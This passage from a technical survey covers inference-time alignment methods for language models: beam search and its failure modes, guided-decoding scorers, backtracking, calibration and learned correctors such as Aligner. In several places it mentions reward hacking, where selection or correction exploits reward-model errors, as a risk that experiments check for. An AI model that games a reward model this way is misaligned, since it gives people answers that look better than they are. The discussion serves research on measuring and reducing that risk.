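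For Llama-3.1-8B, each additional token per answer takes about 0.65 gigabytes of memory across 5,000 answers, so 60 gigabytes of free memory fills after about 90 tokens, when the first cut is made. In the example with 1,000 answers, stopping every candidate that scored below the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved 85.5% of the tokens. That threshold isn't known in advance, so the method cuts a fixed fraction of candidates.

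On AlpacaFarm, Sun and colleagues report that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 chips to reach the reward that speculative rejection reached on one, in a similar time. This comparison uses reward-model scores, and a method that imitates best-of-N with N in the thousands is also exposed to reward hacking. Speculative rejection does avoid the compounding described above, because every answer it returns is one uninterrupted draw from the reference model. The N-fold limit of best-of-N therefore still applies, with N as the number of answers started. TreeBoN has no such limit, but it can branch from a good opening, while speculative rejection depends on one of its existing candidates continuing well.

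### Retraining the scorer on better answers

A scorer trained only on the reference model's ordinary answers gets few examples of the excellent answers that beam search steers towards. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with iterative value refinement. The reference model writes four answers to each training prompt, and the scorer learns to predict their rewards, as in FUDGE. The scorer then guides the reference model in writing a new set of better answers, and its training continues on those.

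They tested the result using blockwise beam search with W = K. The table gives the average reward on 300 Reddit summaries and 300 conversations. Like CD-Q, VAS is a trained scorer that learns partly from its own predictions.

| Scorer | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS (ordinary reward model) | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Four answers per prompt, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
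| Four answers per prompt, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Without guidance, the summaries scored 3.2. The difference between the first row and the others is direct evidence that training a scorer for unfinished text helps. The second round helped the conversations but hardly helped the summaries, and a third round added only 0.05.

These scores come from the same reward model that trained the scorers. As a separate check against reward hacking, GPT-4 compared guided replies in the conversations with the reference model's own. Replies guided by the refined scorer won 77.5% of comparisons, against 64.9% for FUDGE, 68.5% for VAS and 72.5% for a model trained with DPO. Liu, Li and colleagues estimate that the training took half as much computation as DPO and eight times as much as FUDGE. As in Controlled Decoding, the scorer could be used with other models. One trained on answers from a 3-billion-parameter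 Llama model improved models with 1 and 8 billion parameters by about as much as it improved the original. On prompts designed to make a model misbehave, guidance raised the share of safe answers from 92.9% to as much as 97.5% for a standard Llama model, and from 65.3% to as much as 86.2% for a version with its safeguards removed.

### Spending more on the opening

All the methods so far, apart from speculative rejection, try the same number of candidates for every block. Quamar and colleagues argue for trying more candidates for the first blocks. On 50 prompts about harmful or sensitive requests, the variance in scores among candidates for the same block fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. Once an answer has begun by refusing or agreeing to help, the candidates for later blocks are similar, so choosing among them makes little difference.

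AdaSearch is blockwise best-of-K with a K that changes from block to block. With a total of twelve candidates for four blocks, for example, it might draw six, three, two and one instead of three for each. In a small test, the best results came when each block got 40% to 60% as many candidates as the one before.

Quamar and colleagues tested AdaSearch with eight language models on two safety datasets, on generating positive film reviews, and on GSM8K. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it had a higher win rate than best-of-30 in 31 of 32 comparisons, at what they count as an equal budget. They report improvements of over 10% in the abstract, but only seven of the 32 exceed ten percentage points. The largest was on GSM8K with Mistral-7B, from 53.7% to 77.2%. The one loss was also on GSM8K, with the weakest model. These win rates count ties as losses rather than half-wins.

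They describe their scorers as process reward models, but only the one for mathematics was trained to judge steps. The safety experiments used a general reward model with 0.3 billion parameters, trained on ordinary preference data. It still worked on unfinished text, which supports Sun and colleagues' more optimistic view, at least where the first sentence shows whether an answer is safe.

AdaBeam applies the same idea to W and sets K to the current W. A constant width of three over four blocks generates 3 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 30 blocks, and AdaBeam generates the same total with a beam that starts wide and narrows. Across four models on one of the safety datasets, it won 78.6% to 86.4% of comparisons with the unguided model. A constant width did 1.7 to 5.4 points worse, and a beam that started narrow and widened did worse still.

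The three schedules ranked in the same order on GSM8K with AdaSearch, so avoiding early mistakes seems to matter in arithmetic too. Quamar and colleagues do not claim that this holds for every task. A story may depend on its final twist, or a program on its last line, and a schedule that has used up its candidates by then leaves no alternative endings to choose from.

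## Why a wider beam can lower quality

A wider beam compares more unfinished answers in each round. This helps good openings survive, but it also makes the prefix scorer more likely to overrate a bad one. Best-of-N has a similar problem at large N, where more of the choices result from the reward model's errors. In beam search, scoring errors also build up from one round to the next.

Beam search selects the highest-scoring branches after every block, and each selection can discard the best branch. If that branch has a 95% chance of surviving each selection, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten selections and a 29% chance of surviving 24.

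Beam search cannot recover a dropped branch, even if the scorer correctly gives the surviving branches low scores a few blocks later. In best-of-N, the reward model scores the whole answer, so a clumsy first sentence does little harm if the rest makes up for it.

The surviving beams also come to resemble one another, and can end up differing only in their endings. With W = 4, K = 4 and a scorer that selects at random, any two survivors of a round have a 3 in 15 (20%) chance of continuing the same beam. After ten rounds, two survivors descend from different openings only 11% of the time. A real scorer usually makes the beams converge faster, because the continuations of a highly rated beam tend to score well too.

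### A model of overestimation

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, try to calculate how wide a beam should be. In their model, a candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. One of the $n$ candidates in a round is correct, and the true quality of each wrong candidate is lower by $\Delta$.

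The highest score among the $n-1$ wrong candidates lies, on average, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$ above their true quality. The correct candidate gets only one draw and no such bonus. The bonus equals the quality gap when

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Dalal and colleagues treat $\hat n$ as the largest useful number of candidates. In their experiments $K$ equals $W$, so each round has $W^2$ candidates and the largest useful width is the square root of $\hat n$, rounded down.

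| Quality gap divided by noise ($\Delta/\sigma$) | Largest useful number of candidates | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Because of the exponential, improving the scorer helps far more than widening the beam. The limit is only a rough guide, though. At $\Delta/\sigma = 2.33$, the formula gives a limit of 16 candidates, but the one correct candidate still gets the top score about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Dalal and colleagues call the limit conservative because beam search keeps the best W candidates and a real pool may contain several correct ones.

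The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that only one candidate is correct. If a fixed share of candidates is correct instead, correct candidates benefit from lucky errors too. A larger pool then lowers accuracy only if the errors favour wrong candidates, for example through the wider spread of scores that Yano and colleagues found. The model explains how lucky errors can make a search discard a rare good branch, but it doesn't show that a wide search must do worse than no search.

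### Accuracy by width with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues tested widths from 1 to 4 on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects that include mathematics, medicine and logic. They used three reference models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and treated each reasoning step as a block. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the reference model, with more probable text scoring higher. The other was the Math-Shepherd process reward model. At width 1, the system generates only one continuation at each step, so there is no selection. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

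| Reference model and scorer | W = 1 | W = 2 | W = 3 | W = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

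Search guided by perplexity helped none of the models and seems to have harmed two of them. The standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, so the size of the harm is uncertain. With the process reward model, all three models did best at width 4, the widest tested. Nobody knows at what width quality would start to fall, because testing a wider beam would have taken too much compute. At width 4, one run on one subject took about a week on a single A100 chip.

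Dalal and colleagues conclude that the largest useful width is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model. They infer these widths from the accuracies, without measuring $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, so the results are consistent with the formula but don't test it.

In tests of Mistral-7B on high-school biology, the perplexity scores of the top two candidates differed by less than 0.1 points in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. At the second step of one question, a branch heading for the wrong option beat one heading for the right option by 0.009 points. Dalal and colleagues suggest treating such small margins as a warning sign, since an operator can measure them without knowing the right answers. However, candidates with nearly the same content also get nearly the same score, and then the choice between them hardly matters. A more reliable suggestion of theirs is to compare width 2 with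 width 1 on a small set of questions with known answers, and to widen the beam only if accuracy improves.

### A counterexample with an error-free scorer

Beam search can also fail when the scorer makes no estimation errors at all. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, construct an example, shown here for answers of 20 characters. Each character is 0 or 1, and the reference model chooses between them with equal probability. The rewards are as follows:

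- An answer that starts with 0 and ends with ten 0s has a reward of 1.
- Any other answer that starts with 0 has a reward of 0.
- An answer that starts with 1 has a reward of 1/512, whatever follows.

The scorer gives each prefix the exact average reward of the reference model's completions. After an opening 0, the model writes ten 0s at the end with probability 1/1,024, so this opening has a value of 1/1,024. An opening 1 has a value of 1/512, twice as high.

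The next nine characters don't affect the reward, so these values don't change. After ten characters, there are 512 prefixes that start with 1, and all of them outrank every prefix that starts with 0. A beam of any width up to 512 has therefore dropped all the good answers, and it returns an answer with a reward of 1/512. Best-of-600 generates about as many characters as a beam of width 512 and finds an answer with a reward of 1 about a quarter of the time. Sampling answers in proportion to their reference probability times their reward finds one a third of the time.

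The failure depends on the kind of value function. An average over the reference model's completions predicts how well that model would finish the text without further selection, but beam search continues to select. After the tenth character, the scorer could easily have guided an answer towards ten 0s, because the value of the prefix doubles with each correct 0. If the scorer instead gave each prefix the best reward still reachable, the opening 0 would have a value of 1, and beam search would find a perfect answer even with a single beam.

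FUDGE, CD-Q and Math-Shepherd all estimate the average. The value $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$ is a compromise that gives high rewards more weight and approaches the best reachable reward as $\beta$ goes to zero. Rohatgi and colleagues show that using this value can fail too. In a variant of the example in which an opening 1 earns a reward of 1/2, beam search with a width of up to 512 still drops every perfect answer at $\beta = 0.08$.

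These examples are artificial, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that beam search finds higher rewards than sampling in some other cases. In practice, beam search is most likely to discard an ambitious opening that the reference model usually continues badly but sometimes turns into an excellent answer.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method called VGB, which can delete the latest part of an answer and try again. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree and moves through it at random. From the current prefix, the options are:

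1. Go back one block, with a weight equal to the estimated value of the current prefix.
2. Add a block, with a weight equal to the reference model's probability for that block times the estimated value of the extended prefix.

Suppose the current prefix has a value of 0.2, and the model continues it in one of two equally likely ways, with values of 0.3 and 0.1. The weights are 0.2 for going back, 0.15 for the better continuation and 0.05 for the worse one, so the system goes back half the time. This holds for any prefix if the values are exact, because the value of a prefix is the average value of its continuations. If the scorer has overrated the prefix and the continuations average only 0.05, the system goes back 80% of the time. (The full method also stays where it is on half of all steps, which the proof requires.)

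The aim is to sample answers in proportion to their reference probability times a weight that depends on their reward, such as $e^{r/\beta}$. Guidance at every token is meant to do the same, but small errors accumulate. If the system should choose evenly between "a" and "b", but its scorer overrates every text ending in "a" by 10%, it chooses "a" 52.4% of the time. Over 400 letters, this adds about ten "a"s, or about one standard deviation.

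VGB removes such errors if the system knows the exact reward of every finished answer and each estimated value is within a fixed factor of the true one. The distribution of its answers then approaches the intended one, and poor estimates only make it slower. The number of steps in one walk grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks. The walk often stops at an unfinished answer, so the system repeats it until it produces a finished one, which raises the total number of steps to about the cube of the number of blocks. If only a high reward matters, the system can draw several answers with VGB and keep the one with the highest reward.

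The condition on the estimates is hard to meet. Ordinary regression gives values with a small absolute error, but an estimate of 0.01 for a prefix whose true value is 0.001 is still ten times too high. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small absolute error isn't enough in the worst case.

They tested VGB on several small tasks:

- **Brackets.** A small model had to complete strings of matching brackets, starting from openings unlike its training data. Rohatgi and colleagues tried blockwise best-of-K with many block lengths and numbers of candidates. No setting beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.
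- **Python tests.** Qwen-2.5-0.5B had to write valid test cases for a function. The error in the distribution of their lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with guidance at every step. The two methods were about equal on the types of objects in the tests and on the share of distinct tests.
- **Avoiding a letter.** The same model had to write English text without the letter "e". GPT-4o-mini judged the text from VGB more coherent than text from a method that simply blocks every token containing an "e".

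Most of these gains required more computation. In the bracket task, the competing selection method used a single beam, so the results don't show whether VGB beats a wide beam.

### A guarantee for beam search

In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (September 2026), He, Cheng and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion. They study a different form of beam search, which ranks unfinished answers by the reference model's probabilities and uses a reward model only to choose among complete answers. The system can't access these probabilities directly, so it estimates them by drawing K next tokens for each prefix and counting how often each one appears.

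Let $c$ be 1 divided by the probability of the best answer's least likely token, so $c = 50$ if that probability is 2%. He et al. prove that plain beam search may need more than $c^2/16$ draws per prefix, or 156 in this case, to have a 50% chance of keeping the best answer.

The proof uses a model that gives the right token a probability of 2% at each of the first two steps and spreads the remaining first-step probability over a huge vocabulary. A nearly impossible first token that appears once in 156 draws gets an estimated probability of 1/156. If the model then gives each of two next tokens a probability of 50%, the estimate for each resulting pair is about 0.32%. The right pair has a probability of 0.04%, so it is outranked by many of these wrong pairs, which fill the beam.

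A confidence filter remedies this by discarding every token whose share of the draws falls below a threshold. He et al. set the threshold just below the right token's true probability. The number of draws needed per prefix then grows roughly in proportion to $c$ instead of $c^2$, and the total for the search grows with the cube of the answer's length, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Best-of-N draws complete answers. If each right token has a probability of 50%, a specific answer of 20 tokens appears about once in a million draws, and one of 40 tokens about once in a trillion. Doubling the length makes the filtered search use only about eight times as much compute. Its advantage is smaller if many different texts are correct, because best-of-N needs to find only one of them. If a fixed share of complete answers is correct, the number of draws best-of-N needs doesn't grow with answer length.

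The guarantee also depends on the likelihood of the best answer. At every length $t$, its prefix must be at least $e^{\kappa t}$ times as probable as any other prefix, for some positive $\kappa$. This condition is strong because, when two prefixes differ only in their last token, it requires the right token to always be the most probable next one. An operator who can set the temperature to zero would then get the best answer in a single pass, without search. He et al. also give a weaker condition, which allows up to W − 1 rival prefixes at each length to violate the probability requirement. This condition is more realistic and gives a reason to widen the beam.

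Even then, quality is lost if the reward model picks the wrong answer at the end. This loss is at most $2\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ plus the reward model's error on the best answer, where $C$ is the inverse probability of the complete best answer and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error. More draws or a wider beam do not reduce this bound. If $C$ is one million, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1 to keep the first term below 0.1.

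The ideal threshold depends on an unknown probability, so the practical version uses a fixed fraction of the most frequent token's share. He and colleagues tested this version with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 500 multiplications of 4 × 4 matrices, drawing 12 tokens per prefix. The table gives accuracy in per cent for several filter strengths.

| Width | No filter | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
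| 2 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 31.8 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 51.2 | 47.2 | 37.4 |
| 8 | 53.6 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 36.4 |

A wider beam clearly helped here, although it took more compute. The filter's benefit is less certain. Its best setting added 1.4 to 3.0 points, but a setting of 0.3, which was best at width 2, lowered accuracy at widths 4 and 8.

Dalal and colleagues found no benefit from ranking by the model's own confidence, but matrix multiplication suits this approach unusually well because each problem has one correct result and every step follows from the numbers already written. He and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more common, so some of the gain may come from removing errors that the high temperature caused. Their baselines don't include a single answer at temperature zero, which would have shown how much of the gain came from this.

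### What calibration changes

A process reward model is calibrated if, for example, the reference model reaches a correct answer from 70% of the prefixes scored 0.7. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that even leading process reward models are often too optimistic, especially with weaker reference models and harder problems. Part of the reason is that the chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution, and the process reward model doesn't take that model's identity as an input.

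To correct the scores, Park and colleagues estimate success rates from repeated completions, as Math-Shepherd does, but they generate the completions with the reference model that the scorer will guide. They then retrain the final layer of the process reward model to predict several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A low quantile is a cautious estimate.

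Calibration by itself doesn't improve the choice between candidates. Like best-of-N, beam search uses only the order of the scores, so lowering them all by the same amount changes nothing. Nor would it help in the counterexample above, where the scores were already exact averages. It matters when the system uses a score to decide how much to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability $q$ is

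$$\frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For $q = 95\%$, that is 5 attempts at $p = 50\%$ and 29 at $p = 10\%$. If the scorer reports 50% when the truth is 10%, the system stops after 5 attempts and has a correct answer among them only 41% of the time.

For beam search, Park and colleagues calculate this number from the lowest estimate among the beams, then divide it by the beam width W to set how many continuations each beam gets. With four beams and a target of 95%, each beam gets two continuations if the lowest estimate is 50% and eight if it is 10%. They report that this saves computation on mathematics benchmarks while maintaining accuracy. As with best-of-N, the system still needs a scorer that can recognise a correct answer.

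### Open-ended answers

The calibration results come entirely from mathematics, and He and colleagues tested only matrix multiplication and simulated models. MR-BEN covers more subjects, but its questions have definite answers. Of the experiments in this section, only generating text without the letter "e" comes close to open-ended writing, but a program can check that constraint exactly.

An open-ended request has no single correct branch, so the quantities in these theories are harder to define. The reward model that Mudgal and colleagues used for helpfulness agreed with people on 70.9% of pairs. If its errors follow a bell curve and people's choices are correct, this corresponds to a $\Delta/\sigma$ of about 0.8, for which the formula of Dalal and colleagues gives a limit of two candidates. But best-of-N with far more candidates improved the win rate in the experiments of Mudgal and colleagues,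 so the formula can't set the width for such requests.

The only direct evidence comes from tests by Zhou and colleagues on summaries and film reviews. They varied the number of beams but kept the total number of candidates fixed, so it is still unknown how wide a larger search would have to be before readers found its summaries or letters worse.

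## Learned correction: a second model that rewrites the answer

Best-of-N and beam search can only return text that the reference model has written, whereas a corrector can add what every draft lacks. With a corrector, the probability of a final answer $y$ is

$$\pi'(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} \pi_{\text{ref}}(d \mid x)\, \mu(y \mid x, d)$$

where $d$ runs over all possible drafts and $\mu(y \mid x, d)$ is the probability that the corrector turns draft $d$ into $y$.

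The N-fold limit of best-of-N does not apply to correction, so an answer that the reference model would write once in a billion attempts can become the usual one. Poor coverage therefore matters less. But the operator cannot cap the divergence from the reference model by choosing N, and how far the answers move depends on what the corrector learned in training.

### Learning from worse and better answers

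An early corrector of this kind needed no human-written corrections. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, used only a value function, which scores complete answers. For arithmetic problems, it was a program that checks the result. Training works as follows:

1. The reference model writes several answers to each training prompt, and the value function scores them.
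2. The system pairs each answer with the higher-scoring answers to the same prompt. The worse answer in a pair serves as the draft and the better one as the target.
3. The corrector learns to write the target when given the prompt and the draft.
4. The corrector then writes corrections of its own, which join the pool of answers, and the process repeats from step 2.

Not all pairs are equally useful. The system samples a pair of draft $d$ and target $y$ with a probability proportional to

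$$e^{\alpha\,(v(y) - v(d)) + \beta\, s(d, y)}$$

where $v$ is the value and $s$ measures how similar the two texts are. Suppose that two targets improve a draft by the same amount, one with a similarity of 0.9 and the other with 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the system picks the closer one about twice as often. The corrector thus learns to repair a draft instead of starting afresh.

In the main experiment, the models answered GSM8K problems by writing short Python programs. The reference model was GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the corrector was a separately trained copy of it. One round of correction raised accuracy from 8.6% to 21.3%. In one case, the draft gave the time spent grooming two dogs in minutes although the question asked for hours, and the corrector inserted a division by 60.

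Welleck and colleagues also trained a corrector to remove toxic language from text generated by GPT-2. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Up to three rounds of correction reduced this share from 52.0% to 2.6%, while the text remained almost as fluent. But the same classifier scored toxicity in both training and evaluation, so the experiment could not have detected reward hacking.

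### When correction makes good answers worse

A corrector can also break a draft that was right. Welleck and colleagues ran the GSM8K experiment a second time with a checker that sent only wrong drafts to the corrector, and accuracy rose from 21.3% to 24.2%. The difference of about 3 percentage points comes from correct drafts that the corrector had spoiled in the first run, and these made up about 35% of all correct drafts. The corrector spoiled about 10% of correct drafts on a mixture of easier arithmetic problems and about 1% on the easiest set.

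Suppose that the reference model's accuracy is $a$ and that the corrector fixes a fraction $f$ of wrong drafts and spoils a fraction $s$ of correct ones. Accuracy after correction is

$$a' = a\,(1 - s) + (1 - a)\, f$$

which is an improvement only if $a$ is below $f/(f+s)$. On GSM8K, $f$ was about 17% and $s$ about 35%, so the threshold is 33%. A corrector with these rates helps a model that is right 9% of the time but harms one that is right 40% of the time.

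Welleck and colleagues applied a small corrector to an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, roughly a hundred times its size, and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 36.8% to 45.0%. But they corrected only the drafts that a checker had found to be wrong. If the corrector had rewritten every draft and made 35% of the correct ones wrong, accuracy would have fallen to about 32%. An operator who has a reliable checker could also use it to select among several samples.

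### How Aligner learns to edit

Open-ended answers have no such checker. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a corrector for such answers on triples of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. They collected 27,000 questions and had open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The final dataset has about 50,000 triples.

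Training minimises the average negative log-probability of the corrected answer $c$, given the question and the original answer $d$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(c \mid x, d)\right]$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a longer input. To justify it, Ji and colleagues start from the sum over drafts above. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so

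$$-\log \pi'(c \mid x) \le -\log \mu_\phi(c \mid x, d) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(d \mid x)$$

The last term does not depend on the corrector, so training the corrector lowers an upper bound on the combined loss of the two models. Training requires the reference model's text but not its weights or probabilities, so the method also works with models available only through an API.

The corrector first goes through a warm-up, in which it learns to copy the original answer, and then trains on the corrections. Ji and colleagues tried using 2% to 50% of the data for the warm-up and report that the warm-up improved the final result, although the best share was hard to determine.

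Copying and editing a draft may require a smaller model than writing one. To add a request for a date to the landlord message, a corrector can copy the existing sentences and write one new one. Ji and colleagues argue that because the draft already contains most of the content, the corrector can mainly adjust the answer to what people want instead of working it out. They also found a direction in a corrector's internal activations that controls how much it edits. Shifting the activations along it changed the amount of editing almost linearly, from copying to heavy rewriting.

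The argument does not cover mistakes that the corrector cannot detect. If the draft gives the wrong legal deadline for repairs, a corrector that lacks the correct information will probably copy it. On MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, Aligner's 7-billion-parameter corrector improved Llama2-7B-Chat by a reported 12.8% but GPT-4 by only 0.1%, which fits this concern.

### Aligner's results

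Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested each with 11 reference models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama2-70B-Chat. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so these results are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 and human annotators compared each corrected answer with the original, and the reported percentage is

$$\omega = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}}$$

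The win rate used elsewhere equals $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\omega}{2}$, so an improvement of 20% means a win rate of 60%. This could come from 60 wins and 40 losses, or from 20 wins and 80 ties, so the percentage does not show how many answers got worse.

The table gives $\omega$ in per cent, averaged over the 11 reference models.

| Test | 2B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Dialogue (empathy) | 66.6 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
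| DialogSum (summaries of dialogues) | 36.4 | 55.2 | 59.8 |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 17.0 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
| HarmfulQA, helpfulness | 18.8 | 16.1 | 17.9 |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 19.7 | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | 23.4 | 26.4 | 27.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 4.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Ji and colleagues report that the 7B corrector's gain in helpfulness averages 68.9% on E-Dialogue and DialogSum, and 21.9% on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two sets of prompts about harmful topics. The lower average corresponds to a win rate of 61%. The higher one is weak evidence of general helpfulness, since it comes from two specific tasks. Ji and colleagues also prepared 4,300 training prompts from E-Dialogue, so the gains on that dataset may partly reflect training on similar prompts.

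Some reference models did worse with a corrector than alone. On HarmfulQA, the 7B corrector lowered helpfulness by 6.6% for Llama2-70B-Chat (a win rate of 46.7%), 5.7% for Llama2-7B-Chat and 1.0% for Vicuna-33B. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 lost between 0.2% and 1.2% with each of the three correctors.

Length may explain part of this pattern, because people and AI judges often prefer longer answers. On average, correction more than tripled the length of Claude 2's answers, and Claude 2 had the largest helpfulness gain on HarmfulQA, 69.4% with the 7B corrector. Correction shortened the answers of all three models that lost helpfulness there. Ji and colleagues did, however, instruct GPT-4 to watch for verbosity. On AlpacaEval, where the length-adjusted win rate controls for length better, the 2B corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 55.0% to 58.3%.

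### Prompted self-critique as an alternative

A simpler way to revise an answer is to ask the reference model to criticise and improve it. Ji and colleagues tested two versions of this method. One used prompts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles, but without the training. The other used an earlier procedure called Self-Critique. The table gives $\omega$ in per cent, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness.

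| Reference model | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-Critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.0 / 9.7 | 26.6 / 15.3 | 17.5 / 26.9 |
| Alpaca2-7B | 20.0 / 24.1 | 30.1 / 14.4 | 36.6 / 58.9 |
| Beaver-7B | 5.0 / 7.7 | 12.8 / −11.6 | 15.4 / 9.0 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | −0.5 / 27.4 | 15.0 / 11.1 | 17.8 / 19.5 |

Aligner had the best result in six of the eight comparisons. It lost to both kinds of prompting on GPT-4's helpfulness, and to the Constitutional AI prompts on Llama2-13B-Chat's harmlessness. GPT-4 was by far the strongest model tested, and was plausibly better than a 7B corrector at making its own answers helpful. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 was, so self-critique may now be harder to beat, at least for helpfulness.

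Ji and colleagues also report that Aligner beat best-of-5 and best-of-10, but they do not name the reward model that selected those answers.

### Training cost compared with DPO and RLHF

Ji and colleagues estimate that aligning a 7B reference model with DPO takes 1.125 times the training resources of Aligner-7B, and that RLHF takes 2.25 times. For a 70B reference model, the ratios are 11.25 and 22.5, because the reference model is ten times larger while the corrector stays the same size. Ji and colleagues assume for RLHF that all four models used in training are the same size.

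Aligner therefore saves little compared with DPO when the reference model is the same size as the corrector. Its advantage comes from using a small corrector for a large model and reusing it with other models without further training. The estimate leaves out the work of writing 50,000 corrections and the compute needed to run a second model on every request.

### How much comes from the training data

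GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections in Aligner's training set, people wrote 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat wrote 7%. The remaining 23% may be answers that Ji and colleagues left unchanged because they already met the principles. A 7B corrector trained on this data learns to imitate revisions by people and much stronger models, so its success does not show that a small model can discover how to improve a large one's answers.

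Ji and colleagues ran a comparison that gives a rough idea of how much correction adds beyond the training data. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small and poorly aligned model, and compared it with the original Alpaca-7B plus a corrector. With their own dataset, correction beat supervised fine-tuning by 23.1% in helpfulness but only 0.4% in harmlessness. If the fine-tuned model learned from the same corrected answers, the data can explain almost all of the gain in harmlessness, while the correction step added helpfulness. The corrected system also ran two models for each answer instead of one.

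Correctors can work without strong revisers. Ji and colleagues also trained correctors on public preference datasets, which contain pairs of better and worse answers, and these beat RLHF and DPO models trained on the same data. With PKU-SafeRLHF, whose answers all come from Alpaca-7B, the margin over RLHF was 8.7% in helpfulness and 8.8% in harmlessness. With their own dataset, which includes the strong revisers' revisions, the margins were 24.4% and 21.9%. The datasets differ in other ways too, but these figures suggest that much of Aligner's advantage depends on good revisions. Training correctors on the same questions, with revisions from models of different strengths, would test this directly.

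### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner waits for the complete draft. In *Stream Aligner*, Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025) proposed correcting each sentence as soon as the reference model has written it:

1. The reference model writes the next sentence.
2. The corrector reads the question, the answer so far and the new sentence, and either copies the sentence or rewrites it.
3. The corrected sentence becomes part of the answer, and the reference model continues from there.

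If the landlord message opens with an insult, the corrector replaces the insult before it can influence the second sentence. Like beam search, the method intervenes while the model is writing, but it doesn't need several candidates because the corrector can write a better sentence itself. The method also shortens the wait for the first words. The training data consists of single sentences revised by GPT-4 and two large open models.

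In mathematics, each correction helps the reference model continue from a correct step, so the corrector doesn't have to solve the whole problem. On 700 MATH problems, an 8B corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct by 11.3 percentage points, and a 2B corrector raised it by 6.1. The gain for the stronger Llama3-70B-Instruct was only 3.5 points with an 8B corrector. Lou and colleagues report that a 2B sentence-level corrector did about as well on this model as a 70B corrector that rewrites the complete answer.

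The results for open-ended questions are less clear. The table gives $\omega$ in per cent for Llama2-70B-chat with a 2B corrector. Each round adds one corrected sentence, so later rounds lengthen the answer rather than revise the same text again.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 46.9 | 63.2 | 76.1 | 62.7 | 41.2 | 27.9 | 9.9 |
| Harmlessness | −30.6 | −29.2 | 9.7 | −13.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 22.2 |

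Lou and colleagues attribute the fall in helpfulness to answers becoming too wordy, and the large swings in harmlessness to an unstable evaluation. Their headline gains of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness both come from round 7, the best round for harmlessness. At round 10, the gains were 9.9% and 22.2%.

Lou and colleagues compare these numbers with gains of 21.3% and 7.2% for Aligner. Those gains match the ones Ji and colleagues published for their 2B corrector on HarmfulQA, but Lou and colleagues drew their test questions from another dataset. The comparison therefore probably does not show how the two methods would rank on the same questions.

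### Training a model to correct itself

A single model can also learn both to answer and to correct. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) began by testing Gemini 1.5 Flash without such training. They had it solve MATH problems, told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The model corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

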